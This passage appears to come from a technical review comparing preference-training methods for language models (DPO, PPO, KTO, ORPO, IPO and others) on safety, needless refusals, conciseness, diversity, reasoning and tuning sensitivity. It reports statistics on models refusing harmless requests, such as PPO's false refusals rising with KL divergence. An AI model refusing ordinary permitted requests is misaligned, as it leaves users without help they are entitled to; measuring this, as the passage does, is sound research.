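Models with similar benchmark averages can feel quite different to use. Janiak and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of general and safety comparisons and measured several kinds of behaviour. Besides DPO and PPO, they tested Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual responses labelled desirable or undesirable, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to supervised training and needs no reference policy.

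The table gives results at a sampling temperature of 1 on test sets that differ from the training data. Factuality and conciseness are the shares of responses that the judge considered at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers guidance or a safe alternative.

| Behaviour | Test set | Supervised | DPO | PPO | KTO | ORPO |
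|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | BeaverTails | 58.1% | 11.0% | 17.9% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
| Unsafe answers | DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 34.3% | 45.8% |
| Needless refusals | AlpacaEval | 1.4% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Factuality | AlpacaEval | 60.5% | 66.2% | 58.9% | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Conciseness | AlpacaEval | 48.7% | 25.6% | 56.1% | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| Proactivity | BeaverTails | 9.9% | 63.2% | 46.1% | 36.8% | 22.7% |

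DPO and PPO were the safest of the five. In the SafeRLHF results, by contrast, ordinary DPO was far behind PPO. The data may explain some of the difference, because Janiak and colleagues kept only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. In the earlier filtering experiment, restricting the data to such pairs raised DPO's safety rate to 95.8%.

#### Refusals

PPO refused more harmless requests than DPO at a temperature of 1 but fewer at 0.1, where PPO refused 0.9% and DPO 2.2%. These figures don't show that either method generally refuses more. Distance from the reference policy probably matters more than the choice of method. Janiak and colleagues found that PPO's false refusals rose steeply when its KL divergence exceeded 6, so they chose a penalty strong enough to keep it below that.

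When the models refused, the DPO-trained ones more often explained the danger or suggested an alternative, possibly in part because their responses were longer. Razin and colleagues found that refusals fell after DPO training, but they did not run a matched PPO comparison. Their result shows that DPO can reduce refusals when trained on pairs of very similar responses, but it does not show that PPO would have avoided the fall.

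#### Length

DPO's responses to general instructions were much less concise than PPO's. The training data tended to favour longer answers, and DPO seems to have learned this preference more strongly. That fits the earlier finding that small models trained with DPO extrapolate from length.

But this is weaker evidence than the 30-point gap suggests. Conciseness was the hardest quality to judge, and human annotators agreed with the judge only 63% of the time. PPO's KL divergence limit also kept it close to the supervised model, whose answers were already fairly concise, while DPO had no such limit. The two methods were almost equally concise on Reddit summaries. Janiak and colleagues add that an earlier PPO model, trained on the general data without the safety pairs, did produce long responses. PPO is therefore not inherently brief, and comparing response lengths at equal KL divergence would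 be more informative.

#### Variety

Janiak and colleagues measured diversity by sampling 16 responses to each prompt and averaging three measures of how much they differed. On AlpacaEval, the average was 0.522 for DPO and 0.536 for both PPO and the supervised model. The gap was wider on a measure based on the meaning of whole responses, with DPO at 0.261, PPO at 0.302 and the supervised model at 0.288. On Reddit summaries, however, DPO's responses varied more than PPO's (0.362 versus 0.340).

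Earlier research found that RLHF reduces diversity compared with supervised training, and the paper presents its own results as consistent with this. But at this temperature, PPO's responses varied more than the supervised model's on two of the four test sets. These results give no good reason to choose DPO or PPO to preserve variety.

#### Reasoning and malformed output

Ivison and colleagues observed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to work through maths and reasoning problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. This may explain some of PPO's advantage in reasoning. PPO trains on answers sampled from the model itself, so it can reinforce step-by-step answers when they get higher rewards, whereas DPO can teach the model to write out steps only if the comparisons in its dataset favour them.

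The clearest example of malformed output is the meaningless code that the DPO-trained model produced on CodeContests. None of the chat results above measures how often responses were garbled or repetitive, so it is unclear whether DPO and PPO differ in this respect in ordinary conversation.

All these behavioural results come from a few models. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA, the DPO model was safer than the KTO model. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen2, leaving out PPO, the DPO model gave unsafe answers to 42.4% of the BeaverTails prompts and the KTO model to 16.9%.

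### When direct methods have equal tuning

A weak DPO result might reflect a flaw that a better direct method would fix. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether the proposed replacements improve on DPO when all the methods share the same supervised stage and get a similar hyperparameter search over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, including DPO at 91.2% and IPO at 91.4%. With 500 comparisons per method, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so these seven methods are practically indistinguishable. On Arena-Hard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 19.0% with DPO and 19.1% with IPO.

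Tuning could greatly change how well a method appeared to perform. Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), the weakest method on summaries, won 87.2% of comparisons, but 43.4 points of that came from adding a tuned $\beta$. ORPO normally combines supervised and preference training in one stage. Giving it a separate supervised stage raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

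The choice between pairwise and pointwise losses did matter for the 8-billion model. *Pairwise* losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and the four methods that use them (DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard. The other four methods use *pointwise* losses, which push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, and scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, all four pairwise methods would outscore all four pointwise ones only 1.4% of the time, because there are 70 ways to choose the top four from eight methods. The gap also appeared with Mistral 7B but not clearly with the 3-billion model.

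Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt up or down together, which doesn't improve their ranking. They limit this conclusion to offline training. Their experiments don't show how these methods compare with PPO, and none of the PPO comparisons above includes IPO.

### Which explanations fit these results

If DPO's main handicap is the lack of fresh samples, iterative DPO should close most of the gap with PPO. It closed about three fifths of the gap on HH-RLHF, and on SafeRLHF it closed the gap in safety but not in helpfulness. On APPS, iterative DPO made the model worse, but as Xu and colleagues describe the procedure, its samples came from the initial model, so it was closer to offline training. In the maths experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO with continually refreshed samples did about as well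 as GRPO. The APPS failure therefore doesn't rule out the sampling explanation, though it shows that exact labels are not enough.

Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause of the collapse on CodeContests. Correct and incorrect programs can share much of their text, and the model probably gave most programs in the dataset a low probability. Both conditions make side effects worse. A related experiment on APPS is consistent with this explanation. When training started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter model instead of the supervised one, DPO's average solve rate fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%. But Xu and colleagues measured solve rates, not the probabilities of correct programs, so displacement remains an inference.

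In general chat, displacement seems to matter much less. The pointwise method Cal-DPO pulls the preferred response's log-ratio up to a positive target, which should prevent the response from becoming less probable. But Cal-DPO scored 15.2% on Arena-Hard, below DPO's 19.0%. IPO's finite margins brought no clear improvement over DPO either. Tuning the learning rate and $\beta$ may already limit how far DPO's margins grow.

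These experiments give little support to the capacity explanation. If PPO wins because limited policy capacity hurts DPO, PPO's lead should shrink as the policy gets larger. On introductory APPS problems, PPO's lead over iterative DPO was 8.5 points at 7 billion parameters, 3.4 at 13 billion and 10.2 at 34 billion. This evidence is not decisive, because data and model limits both change with scale. The gain in maths from a larger reward model is consistent with the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but similar gains did not appear across the other skills.

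Reducing data coverage hurt both methods. When Xu and colleagues trained only on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. The supervised model had scored 0.532, so PPO kept over a third of its improvement and DPO about a seventh. This would be expected if a reward model generalises better from incomplete data, although the subset also contains fewer comparisons.

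Tuning is as likely as any of these to explain a difference of a point or two. Changes to PPO's implementation moved its APPS score by 26 points, and changing $\beta$ alone moved ASFT's win rate by 43. When DPO and PPO were trained on the same data, with some tuning of both, their average scores differed by about one point.

### What developers use now

Recent open training pipelines often use both DPO and reinforcement learning, for different purposes. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) apply supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO on tasks such as maths, where a program can verify the answer. A later 8-billion-parameter version, Tülu 3.1, replaced PPO with GRPO in the last stage. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) uses the same three stages in the same order, with a reinforcement learning algorithm based on GRPO.

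This division of labour makes sense given the evidence, because DPO can learn general preferences from existing comparisons with little compute, while reinforcement learning is most useful where the reward is reliable and the model can find better answers by sampling. However, PPO in the last stage of Tülu 3 is not PPO-based RLHF as defined here, because its reward comes from verified answers and not from a model of human preferences. These pipelines don't show whether DPO or PPO-based RLHF learns better from the same comparisons. They do change the practical decision, since a developer can use DPO first and then run reinforcement learning.
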